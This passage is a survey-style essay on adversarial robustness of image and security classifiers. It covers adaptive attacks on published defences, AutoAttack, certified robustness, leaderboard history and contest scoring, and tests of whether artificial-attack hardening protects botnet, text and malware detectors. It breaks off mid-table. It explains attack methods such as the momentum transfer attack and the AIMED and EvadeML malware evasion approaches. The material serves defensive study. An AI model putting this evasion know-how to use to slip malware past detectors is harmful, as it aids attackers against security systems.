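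Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, all recently published at leading conferences, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). This time the researchers who built the defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but had still overestimated their robustness. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

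This record supports the claim that exact rules make refutation possible, but the rules did little to stop researchers from publishing false claims or reviewers from accepting them. The rules specified what an attacker could submit, but not how hard anyone had to search for attacks before declaring a model robust. Gilmer and colleagues warned that a score so hard to compute exactly could lead to repeated cycles of claims and refutations.

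A looser threat model would not have broken the cycle. Athalye and colleagues note that it is often easy to fool a defence with pictures that exceed its stated limit. If they had used such pictures, the researchers who built the seven defences could have replied that they never claimed to resist them.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to standardize the other half of the rules, the attack, by giving everyone the same one with nothing to tune. They traced many inflated robustness scores to PGD's fixed step size, which each tester had to choose, and to its usual loss, cross-entropy. When the model gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient of this loss to zero, so PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying all of a model's output scores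 by a large number can cause this without changing any of its answers.

Their version of PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best picture so far. For the loss, they proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

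DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_y is the model's output score for the correct label, max z_i is the highest score for any other label, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The ratio is positive when a wrong label scores higher than the correct one. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the ratio, so inflated scores give a model no advantage.

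AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn:

- the new PGD with cross-entropy
- the new PGD with a version of DLR that aims at nine wrong labels, one after another
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients

A picture counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly against all four attacks. The variety matters because some defences completely defeat one type of attack. One CIFAR-10 model classified 79.67% of pictures correctly against the new PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% against all four.

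Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, where the result was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. For 13 models the drop was more than 10 points. Among 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the highest reported robust accuracy was 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced this to 36.45%, which put the model in 17th place, below the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained in 2017 (44.04%). A ranking based on the reported figures would have put that model first and led researchers to pursue the wrong idea.

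A fixed attack has blind spots, as the thirteen defences of 2020 would suggest. Croce and colleagues describe a model whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and simply restarting Square Attack from 30 random points reduced it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack, which does not use gradients, succeeds notably more often than the gradient-based attacks, which have more information and should do better. RobustBench also excludes models that have no gradients, have random components or run an optimisation loop for each image, and its maintainers admit that this may bias the leaderboard.

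For the models that remain, AutoAttack seems close to the best current attack. Scionis and colleagues compared it with a large pool of other attacks across the whole range of budgets. In L-infinity, it scored above 98% on all 30 of their models, where 100% means matching the best attack in the pool on every picture. Someone may still find a better attack, but published scores for this kind of model are probably no longer as much as 30 points too high.

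### Proof in place of attack

Mangal and colleagues want to end the cycle by replacing attacks with certificates. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a particular picture. A model's verified robust accuracy is the share of pictures on which it is both correct and certified. They prove that the model's accuracy can't fall below this figure under any norm-bounded attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

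A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, so together they can closely bracket the true value. In Croce and Hein's tests, the most robust MNIST model at a perturbation limit of 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy under those rules is therefore known to within 0.64 percentage points.

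Such a proof needs a formally defined set of permitted changes, which is the main reason Mangal and colleagues defend Lp norms. They argue that nobody can formally specify what it means in general for two pictures to have the same content. A second neural network could judge this, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless. Mangal and colleagues call Lp robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds, partly because the methods carry over. To certify a model against rotations, for example, researchers can limit the angle much as they limit a pixel value. But a model certified against pixel changes won't necessarily resist rotation.

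The theorem assumes that pictures with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart and that the correct label does not change within ε of any picture. The halfway picture between a 4 and a 9 violates the first condition at a limit of 0.4, and Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits violate the second. The proof for the certified model they tested was sound, but it guaranteed some wrong labels. The model kept the original label on 96 of the 100 digits altered by the automatic attack, including many that people now read differently.

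Certification has also had little effect in practice. Mangal and colleagues observe that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and rarely adopt certified ones. Certifying a small network after training can take up to five minutes per picture and still leave some pictures undecided, so they recommend building certification into the training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that randomised smoothing, which certifies a model by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the picture, still usually guarantees a radius smaller than an imperceptible perturbation. Certificates are a good argument for formal threat models, but they do little to justify how the contests kept score. RobustBench doesn't score certified bounds, because they often greatly underestimate a model's robustness.

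### From 44% to 75%

Researchers could compare models from different years because the budget, the pictures and the attack were fixed. The table gives the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and Hein measured the first two models with AutoAttack in 2020, and the final figure comes from Bunzel's count of RobustBench entries.

| Date of model | Best robust accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
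|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 15.49 |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 6.34 |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.51 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.64 |
| July 2026 | 75.28% | 1.57 |

This is real progress on a fixed test, and accuracy on clean pictures also rose, from 87.14% for the 2017 model to 93.6% for the 2026 leader. But the gains have become smaller, and the most recent is small enough that a better adaptive attack could erase it.

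Much of the rise came from more data and larger networks. All the record-holding models from 2019 to 2021 trained on extra images beyond CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best model trained only on the standard images reached 53.42%, 9.38 points above the 2017 model. That difference, about a third of the total gain up to 2024, is a rough measure of what better training achieved without more data. The true share could be higher or lower, because the leading models differ in several ways at once and some later improvements in method are mixed in with the growth in data.

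By March 2021, a model trained with generated pictures and no outside photographs had reached 64.58%, about two points below the overall leader. Training a classifier on generated pictures was a new idea for this field, but later gains from it depended on better generators and many more pictures.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) started from the training method behind a 2023 model that scored 70.69%. They reached 71.59% with the same amount of training computation by using a smaller network and more data. A larger computing budget then took them to the 2024 record of 73.71%, with a model trained on 300 million different synthetic images. Better planning therefore added 0.9 points and extra computation about 2.1. Another group had gained 0.38 points over the same 2023 model by changing the network's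 architecture.

The basic method hardly changed over this period. Croce and colleagues observed in 2021 that the best entries were still variants of adversarial training with PGD, improved by extra data, stopping training earlier and averaging the network's parameters during training. Bartoldson and colleagues still trained their 2024 model on ten-step PGD attacks, with a loss function from 2019 and a type of network from 2016. The leaderboard reliably showed which refinements worked, but it didn't produce the simple new idea Goodfellow had hoped for, and its rules didn't favour such an idea over a larger training run.

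### The ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants found by fitting. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, which leaves E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes. They estimated that this corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

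Getting there by scale alone would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Training the 73.71% model took a little over 10^21 operations. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and assumes that nobody finds a better method, but it suggests that larger training runs alone won't be enough.

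To find out why the curve should level off below 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the attacked versions. The people got about 64% right on average, some 25 points lower than on the clean versions. If people correctly labelled every picture that the model got right, their accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the formula.

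The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object named in their label. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, so most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the trade-off to spread beyond MNIST, and it had now appeared at the standard CIFAR-10 budget, on about 7% of the test set.

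The three raters were a small panel from the same team, with a stake in the result, and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and sometimes hard to read even when clean. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how people would do against a direct attack, since AutoAttack had aimed these pictures at the model. Still, other researchers have found the same effect with larger pictures, and have also found that attacks fool people more easily when they are made against a robust network. That makes sense if a network that ignores meaningless changes can be fooled only by meaningful ones. Reusing the original labels was therefore most reliable when defences were weak, and becomes less reliable as defences improve.

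Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid pictures from the test. This raises their model's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The remaining gap of about 17 points means that bad labels explain only part of the model's weakness. But AutoAttack builds its changes from each model's responses, so a different model may yield a different set of invalid pictures. Correcting the score properly would mean asking people to label the attacked pictures for every new entry, which the distance limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

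## Whether the contests set the direction or followed it

Researchers were already using distance limits when the first contests opened in 2017, and some of the organizers had helped establish the practice. The contests therefore can't have started the focus on small perturbations. They may still have prolonged or narrowed it by making some kinds of work easier to do and publish, but the evidence for that is thinner.

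### What won in 2017

Google Brain announced its NIPS competition in May 2017, opened it in July and took final entries on 1 October. Kurakin and colleagues wanted a contest because researchers couldn't easily tell whether a new attack was strong or had only beaten a badly implemented defence, or whether a new defence worked or just hadn't yet been tested against the right attack. A proof would settle the matter, but neural networks are hard to analyse, so the organisers proposed a contest between independent teams as an intermediate test. These reasons don't require a distance limit and would apply equally to a contest in which attackers rotated the pictures.

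For the final round, the organisers used 5,000 new photographs, kept secret so that nobody could tune an entry to them. They divided the photographs into batches of 100 and gave each batch an L-infinity budget drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Each attack program received a batch and its budget and had 500 seconds to return altered pictures. The organisers then clipped the pixel values of every picture to keep it within its budget, and ran every defence on the results.

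A defence earned one point for each correct label, and its score was the share of all available points:

score of defence d = (1 / (|A| × N)) × Σ [d(a(x)) = y], summed over all attacks a and pictures x

Here |A| is the number of attacks, N is the number of pictures, and the bracket equals 1 if the defence gives the correct label y and 0 otherwise. The score is an average, so a strong attack counts no more than a weak one. After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack, but did not use this figure in the ranking.

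| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The published totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards these scores, so each defence had to label 725,000 pictures. Against its worst attack, the winning defence, from the TSAIL team at Tsinghua University, labelled only 592 of 5,000 pictures correctly. If it had labelled all 5,000 correctly and performed the same against the other attacks, its average would have risen by 0.6 percentage points. The team was already 3.0 points ahead of the runner-up, so the ranking gave it little reason to look for this weakness.

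The defence in 24th place had the best worst-case accuracy. It would have been the better choice against attackers who learned which method worked and kept using it, while TSAIL's was better against a random mixture of the submitted programs. Neither figure measures accuracy against a white-box attacker, since contestants could neither inspect nor query the defences.

Ranking by the worst case instead of the average would have produced a different winner, but the contest would still have been norm-bounded, because every attack went through the same projection. Using an average and limiting the distance may be faults, but they are separate ones.

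TSAIL also won both attack tracks, with a method well suited to the ban on queries, which meant that attacks had to transfer. An ordinary iterative attack follows the gradient of the attacker's model so closely that it often exploits quirks other models don't share. TSAIL added momentum, an old idea from optimisation:

g_new = μ × g_old + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x_new = clip(x_old + α × sign(g_new))

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Dividing it by the sum of its absolute values stops any one step from dominating. The constant μ sets how much of the earlier directions to keep, α is the step size, and clipping keeps the pixel values valid. Because g accumulates directions over many steps, the attack is less likely to depend on a feature of one model. The attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' single-step baseline.

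TSAIL's defence was a denoiser, a network trained to remove the perturbation before the image reaches a classifier. The team trained it on 20,000 ImageNet photographs that it had altered with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. The training aimed to make a classifier's later layers respond in nearly the same way to the cleaned image and the original, rather than to make the two match pixel by pixel. Kurakin and colleagues acknowledged that defences of this kind had failed against attackers who knew about them, but took TSAIL's result as evidence that such defences could work against attackers who didn't.

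Both methods show that contestants adapted to the rules, but not what they would have studied without a contest.

### Scoring by the smallest successful change

Brendel and colleagues, who ran the Adversarial Vision Challenge in 2018, thought the previous year's format had been too easy for defenders. Attackers who can't query a model have to make all-purpose perturbations, which are much easier to resist than perturbations designed for that model. The new contest therefore let attackers query each model and see its predicted label. The organisers compared this to cryptography, where people come to trust a system when it survives attacks designed specifically to break it.

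They also replaced the average. For each picture, they took the five best attacks and found the smallest L2 change with which any of them fooled the model. The model's score was the median of these distances:

score of model m = median over pictures x of [min over attacks a of ‖a(x, m) − x‖₂]

If the five attacks fool a model on one picture with changes of 4.0, 3.1, 2.5, 1.9 and 0.6, that picture counts as 0.6, the smallest change. A defence with a weakness like TSAIL's could no longer make up for it by resisting weaker attacks.

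The median, which Brendel and colleagues chose to reduce the influence of outliers, has a different drawback. A model would still get a good score if invisible changes fooled it on 49% of the pictures but only large changes fooled it on the other 51%.

The rules set no limit on distance, so an attacker could have rotated a picture or shifted it sideways. But the attack's score was also a median L2 distance, with smaller values better, and even a slight shift can be a very large change in L2. Contestants therefore still had a strong incentive to look for small changes to pixel values.

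The organisers linked their tasks to practical uses, including a stop sign that a machine fails to recognise and a $10 cheque that it reads as $1,000,000. Gilmer and colleagues criticised such scenarios in July of that year. By then, the organisers had reconsidered what attackers should know and how to combine the results, but still used a norm to measure success. The 2017 contest clearly influenced the next one, but the use of a norm, which critics disliked most, predated both contests.

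### Norms before the contests

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. The following year Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method, which limits the L-infinity size of the change to ε. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio made the method iterative, taking many small steps and clipping the picture to within ε of the original after each one. Carlini and Wagner published attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity in the same year. The PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017 is the 2016 iterative attack with a random starting point.

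The people who set the rules for the NIPS 2017 competition and the MIT challenges had already worked under those rules in their own research. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, the three Google Brain researchers on the NIPS competition report, had used a clipping step in their own attack that was the same operation as the projection applied to every contest entry. The MIT group based its public challenges on the threat model from its research.

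Shared software also came before the contests. CleverHans, a library of attack code, dates from 2016, and one of its developers, Nicolas Papernot, later helped organise the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Wieland Brendel and Jonas Rauber, who also helped organise that contest, worked on a similar library called Foolbox. If ready-made code encouraged researchers to keep using norms, it would have done so to some extent without any contests.

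*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also traces what it calls the standard threat model to the 2013 discovery that tiny perturbations fool image classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues credited the same discovery with helping to start the focus on small changes. Security researchers had already studied attacks on spam filters and other learned systems for years, but *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) observes that recent papers on deep networks often seemed to be written without knowledge of this work. Many newcomers therefore had no other threat model in mind.

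Rando and colleagues attribute the choice to the task itself. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and gets the label "dog" has not fooled the classifier, so researchers used a small distance from the original picture as a stand-in for checking that the altered one still showed a cat. They would have faced this problem even without a contest.

The norm-bounded threat model predates the contests, so they did not originate it. They may have kept researchers using it longer by giving them a public ranking to compete on, but testing this would require evidence from after 2017.

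### Public models and fixed budgets

A contest's influence shows most clearly in how researchers tested new attacks. Croce and colleagues, the maintainers of RobustBench, reported in 2021 that it had become common practice to try new L-infinity attacks on public models from two groups, including the MIT group. They suspected that some attacks had overfitted to these few models. On the MIT group's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points.

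Critics of leaderboards worry about this kind of behaviour, in which researchers compete for hundredths of a point against a familiar target. But the models also attracted attackers because they were among the few defences that had withstood repeated attacks, so attackers might have kept returning to them even without a published ranking.

The winning methods also had some influence. TSAIL published longer papers on its momentum attack and its denoiser, and transferable attacks were still an active subject in August 2026, according to a paper list kept by Waseda University. However, researchers had studied transfer before 2017, and the momentum method is a refinement of the 2016 attack. The contest probably drew attention to this work, but it is hard to say how much of it would have happened anyway.

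RobustBench made norm-bounded research even more convenient. By 2021 its library had more than 80 defended models, and researchers could load one or test their own with a few lines of code that named the dataset and the norm. Someone studying rotated pictures or printed signs would have had to gather the models, attacks and earlier results for comparison. The fixed budgets had a similar effect, because a defence could go straight into an existing table only if it was trained for that table's limit, such as 8/255.

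Croce and colleagues started RobustBench with L-infinity and L2 threat models because these were the most studied, and took the budgets from earlier papers. They did not claim that these threat models were the most realistic available, and they planned to add others once the community had widely accepted them. On this evidence, RobustBench was following the field. The policy could still slow a change of direction, because a new threat model would need wide acceptance before it got a leaderboard, and having a leaderboard might help it gain that acceptance.

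RobustBench excludes some types of defence, such as models with random components. Its maintainers considered this unavoidable because nobody had a reliable standard test for those models, but they warned in their broader impact statement that the restrictions "could lead to a potential bias of the community" and discourage some kinds of research.

The maintainers' reasoning therefore also applies to Lp norms, although their statement was not an admission about them. If excluding random defences can discourage work on those defences, excluding rotations can discourage work on rotations. But the maintainers were describing a risk and had not measured any change in what researchers chose to study.

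RobustBench's entries offer a partial check, since the site also ranks models on image damage not caused by an attacker. In 2021 the norm-bounded tables held 101 entries and the image-damage tables held 26, so having a leaderboard did not by itself make image damage as popular a problem as norm-bounded attacks. However, the maintainers took most of these entries from published papers, so the difference largely reflects researchers' existing interests.

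### Counting the papers

If the contests steered the field, the number or type of papers might have changed soon after they began. Brendel and colleagues used Google Scholar to count papers on adversarial examples:

| Year | Papers | Increase over previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11 | |
| 2015 | 64 | 5.8 times |
| 2016 | 167 | 2.6 times |
| 2017 | 612 | 3.7 times |

The yearly total rose about 55-fold in three years, while the number of publications on deep neural networks rose ninefold. The subject was growing quickly well before the NIPS competition opened in mid-2017. Growth was faster in 2017 than in 2016, but slower than in 2015. The contest may have contributed to the 2017 total, but four yearly figures are too few to separate its effect from the growth already under way. Brendel and colleagues also used the figures to argue that their own contest would attract entrants, not to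 investigate the effect of the previous one.

Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The Waseda group continued the list with a classifier trained on the original entries, which had selected another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The totals show that the subject stayed popular, but not which threat models researchers used, because they don't separate norm-bounded attacks from other kinds.

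*A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) comes closer, with a table of 35 papers from 2014 to 2020 arranged by year and norm. Fourteen date from 2017 or earlier, which fits the chronology. But the table can't show whether the share of norm-bounded papers rose after the contests, because it has columns only for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, and its papers are not a random sample.

Later descriptions suggest that norms remained dominant, though none gives a percentage. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* reported in 2020 that most publications used them, with growing interest in alternatives. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that research still largely focused on Lp robustness. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes pixel-based norms as still widely used. Norms could have persisted because leaderboards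 kept researchers working on them, or simply because they were convenient.

A better test would be to sample papers at random from each year since 2014 and record the threat model each one used. If nearly all the papers from 2016 used norm-bounded threat models, the contests had little room to increase that share and could only have delayed its decline. If the share was much lower in 2016 and jumped in 2018, the case that the contests set the direction would be stronger. Even then, the rise might be due to the paper by Mądry and colleagues, which appeared in the same year as the first contests and offered a defence that worked.

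Rando and colleagues describe a shift in the field from image classifiers to language models, even though robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved. That researchers left an unsolved leaderboard problem counts against the idea that contests trapped them. It is weaker evidence about those who stayed with image classifiers, who often kept the same threat model even though they could have changed it without changing their subject.

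### Prizes and benchmarks in the rest of science

Evidence from other fields makes it plausible that the contests had some influence on the direction of research. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007 and 11,539 topics associated with the winners. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at nearly the same rate for the ten years before the prize. Their measures of growth included papers, citations and the number of scientists entering the topic.

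Ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics were producing about 40% more papers than the matched topics and attracting 37% more newcomers, though only 60% of them outgrew their matches. Growth was greater when the prize was for recent work, was specific to one discipline or included money. A machine-learning contest usually has at least the first two features.

Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as statistical, not causal. A prize committee may recognise a promising topic before its promise shows in the publication record, in which case the topic would have grown anyway. Most of these awards, such as the Turing Award in computing, also honour finished work, whereas a contest sets a task and invites people to attempt it.

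The outcome Jin and colleagues measured is different too. They counted papers on a topic, but the dispute over norms is about the rules researchers followed within one. Even if a contest had the same effect on volume, a 40% difference over ten years would be almost impossible to see in a field that more than tripled its output in 2017 alone. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Myers, which found that funding only weakly induces scientists to change direction. If grants have so little influence, a contest may not have much either, although entering a contest requires a much smaller commitment than moving a laboratory to a new subject.

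Benchmarks are a closer comparison than prizes, because researchers use them to choose and justify everyday work. The concern that benchmarks steer research is older than adversarial examples. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) reports that the UCI archive, a shared collection of datasets, had drawn too much effort towards classification and regression at the expense of other problems. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of benchmark tasks can favour some types of model and hold back others that might be important for progress.

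More recent work describes the same pressure on a larger scale. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that research was increasingly concentrated on a small number of datasets, many borrowed from other tasks and supplied by a few powerful institutions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses a related argument by Koch and Peterson that several approaches to AI declined after deep learning took off around 2014, partly because benchmarks suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with scale. They argue that where a high-status publication requires a record score, the safest choice is "incrementally advancing proven methods".

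The CIFAR-10 leaderboard fits that description well, since most of its progress came from refining adversarial training and adding data and computation. Leaderboards therefore plausibly affected how researchers pursued norm-bounded robustness. It is less clear that they led researchers to adopt norm bounds in the first place. A benchmark can favour one method over another on a task that researchers had already chosen, and research may concentrate on a few benchmarks because researchers already share interests, as well as creating those shared interests.

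### Malware as a comparison

Malware research gives some idea of what might have happened under different rules. Many researchers in that field have set no distance limit and required only that the altered program still works. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on tabular data, traces the earliest attacks it found to network intrusion detection. It also describes continuing interest in attacks that respect the constraints of a particular domain.

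Malware researchers had several reasons to develop their constraints that had nothing to do with contests, so image researchers might not have developed similar ones even if the contests hadn't rewarded small perturbations. Malware attackers already existed, and many of the researchers came from computer security, where describing the attacker is a normal part of the work. They also had a practical substitute for the distance limit, because someone can run an altered program and check whether it still does its damage. No comparable test can confirm that an altered picture still shows a cat. The two fields differed in these ways before the first image contest, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the contests.

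Some researchers also adopted norm bounds where no image contest required them. Gilmer and colleagues criticised two malware defences, for example, for assuming an L0 limit. They also cited earlier work on spam that used such a limit but gave a realistic justification for it. The malware examples suggest that researchers copied the threat model from one another's papers, which they could have done without leaderboards.

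Peer review may have influenced defence papers more than any contest did. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, Carlini complained that the only way to get a defence accepted seemed to be to claim that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Carlini considered a realistic and perhaps quite constrained threat model a standard part of computer security. If this account of reviewing is right, a team that protected one spam filter from the spammers it faced would have struggled to publish, whatever the contests rewarded. Different contest rules in 2017 would have given such a team somewhere to compete, but the team would still have needed reviewers who valued a narrow defence.

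## Whether robustness to small perturbations protects against realistic attacks

Even if no real attacker follows the contest rules, training on norm-bounded attacks could be worthwhile if it also stopped realistic ones. It would then be a faster substitute for training on realistic attacks, which are slow to design and run, and much of the criticism of the contests would be weaker. The defenders' argument about necessary conditions doesn't settle whether the training stops realistic attacks, because it concerns only models that fail within the limit.

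Several groups have tested the substitute directly. The most useful experiments harden one model on an artificial attack and another on a realistic attack, then compare both with an ordinary model when all of them face the realistic attack. (Hardening means training or retraining a model on attacked inputs.) A simple way to compare results is to calculate how much of the available gain the artificial attack delivered:

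share of gain = (R_artificial − R_ordinary) / (R_realistic − R_ordinary)

Each R is a model's robust accuracy against the realistic attack. A share of 100% means training on the artificial attack worked as well as training on the realistic one, and 0% means it didn't help.

### Botnets, text and malware

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares training on artificial attacks with training on realistic ones in three fields, using the same number of examples for each.

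In the botnet test, a neural network used statistics about network traffic to look for hijacked computers. Some of these statistics depend on one another. For example, the number of bytes sent must equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection. PGD, with an L2 budget of 12, did not enforce these rules, and none of its examples satisfied them. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes one influential number and then adjusts the related numbers to match. It changes the statistics rather than the traffic itself, but its output always corresponds to traffic that could exist.

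The text classifiers sorted film reviews, tweets and news stories. The artificial attack, DeepWordBug, alters letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attack, TextFooler, swaps in words of similar meaning, such as "faintly" for "poorly". Neither uses an Lp limit, so this part of the study tests training against artificial attacks in general.

For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits Windows programs. It keeps the most successful variants, alters them again, and runs them in a sandbox (an isolated test system) to check that they still work. The artificial attack was PGD, applied to the 24,222 numbers that the detector extracts from each program.

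| Task | Ordinary training | Artificial attack | Realistic attack | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Rbot) | 84.85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Virut) | 70.84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% | 24% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% | 12% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% | 3% |

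Training on examples from the artificial attack fully protected the botnet detector, gave the text classifiers limited protection and did almost nothing for the malware detector. Generating four times as many artificial examples didn't help with text or malware, so the failures weren't due to a shortage of training examples.

The botnet result may look better than it is. The score counts only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged all traffic would also get 100%. Hardening with PGD barely changed performance on clean data, but Dyrmishi and colleagues measured that performance by how well the detector ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic, which doesn't measure how many false alarms it raises in use.

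The text result may look worse than it is, because the model hardened on TextFooler was tested against the same attack it had trained on. Against PWWS, another synonym attack that neither hardened model had seen, training on altered letters produced between 36% and 56% of the available gain. Whether altered letters are unrealistic also depends on the setting. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and only 7.31% of TextFooler's, but Gilmer and colleagues described spammers who misspelled words on purpose.

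The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so PGD had to attack a neural network trained on the same data. PGD's examples may therefore have been poor attacks on the forest. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on examples from MoEvA2, an attack that needs no gradients, didn't help either. It left robust accuracy at 75.75%, slightly below the ordinary detector's. MoEvA2's examples all satisfied the known rules linking the features, but there was no guarantee that a working program could have those features.

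### Direction, size and cost

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by how closely the artificial changes resemble the realistic ones. They compared direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For size, they defined a measure called aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, x_nn)

D is the straight-line distance, x is the original input and x̂ is the attacked version. The reference point x_nn is the nearest unaltered example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. An aggressiveness of 1 therefore means the attack moved the input as far as that example is from the original.

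In the malware test, PGD's artificial examples were very different from the programs that the detector would later face. The average cosine similarity between PGD's changes and AIMED's was only 0.39, and PGD's average aggressiveness was 0.02, compared with 42.26 for AIMED. PGD changed almost every feature by a tiny amount, while AIMED made large changes to a smaller set, many of them recording which system functions a program uses.

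For botnets, the average cosine similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97. PGD and FENCE also made their largest changes to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which botnets commonly exploit.

This explanation fits the malware result but doesn't show why botnets and text differed. The cosine similarity between the two text attacks was 0.89 and 0.92 on the datasets measured, within the botnet range, and their changes were almost equal in size. But on two of the three botnet datasets, FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's. If only direction and size mattered, artificial training should have worked at least as well for text as for botnets. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's in the model's internal representation, by 72% for positive film reviews. That may plausibly be why the results differed, but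 the explanation came after the results and rests on three fields, so it is still a hypothesis.

The case for artificial attacks also depends on how much time they save. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate an example. In text classification, the realistic attack PWWS took 0.57 seconds and the artificial attack DeepWordBug took 0.15. In malware detection, the realistic attack AIMED took 45.3 seconds and the artificial attack PGD took 0.002. The time saving was therefore largest in malware detection, where artificial attacks didn't work as a substitute for realistic ones.

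Even when the ratio is large, the total computing time can still be small. At 45.3 seconds each, the 1,500 AIMED examples that raised robust accuracy to 95.24% would take about 19 hours to generate one after another, which a security company could easily manage. Adversarial training of a large image network needs many more examples because it uses fresh ones throughout training. Someone also has to design the realistic attack, specify what it may change and, for malware, run dangerous programs safely.

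### PDF malware

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports more encouraging results with malicious PDF files. Its main realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file, then uses a sandbox to check that the file is still harmful. Its artificial attack changes the detector's features directly, with an L2 penalty that grows with the size of the change instead of the fixed limit used in the contests.

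They tested four detectors on 100 malicious files. SL2013 and Hidost read a file's structure, meaning how its objects connect. The two versions of PDFRate read its content, such as keyword counts, and its metadata, such as the author's name. The table shows the share of files for which EvadeML failed to evade detection.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Artificial attack | Artificial attack, some features fixed | EvadeML |
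|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
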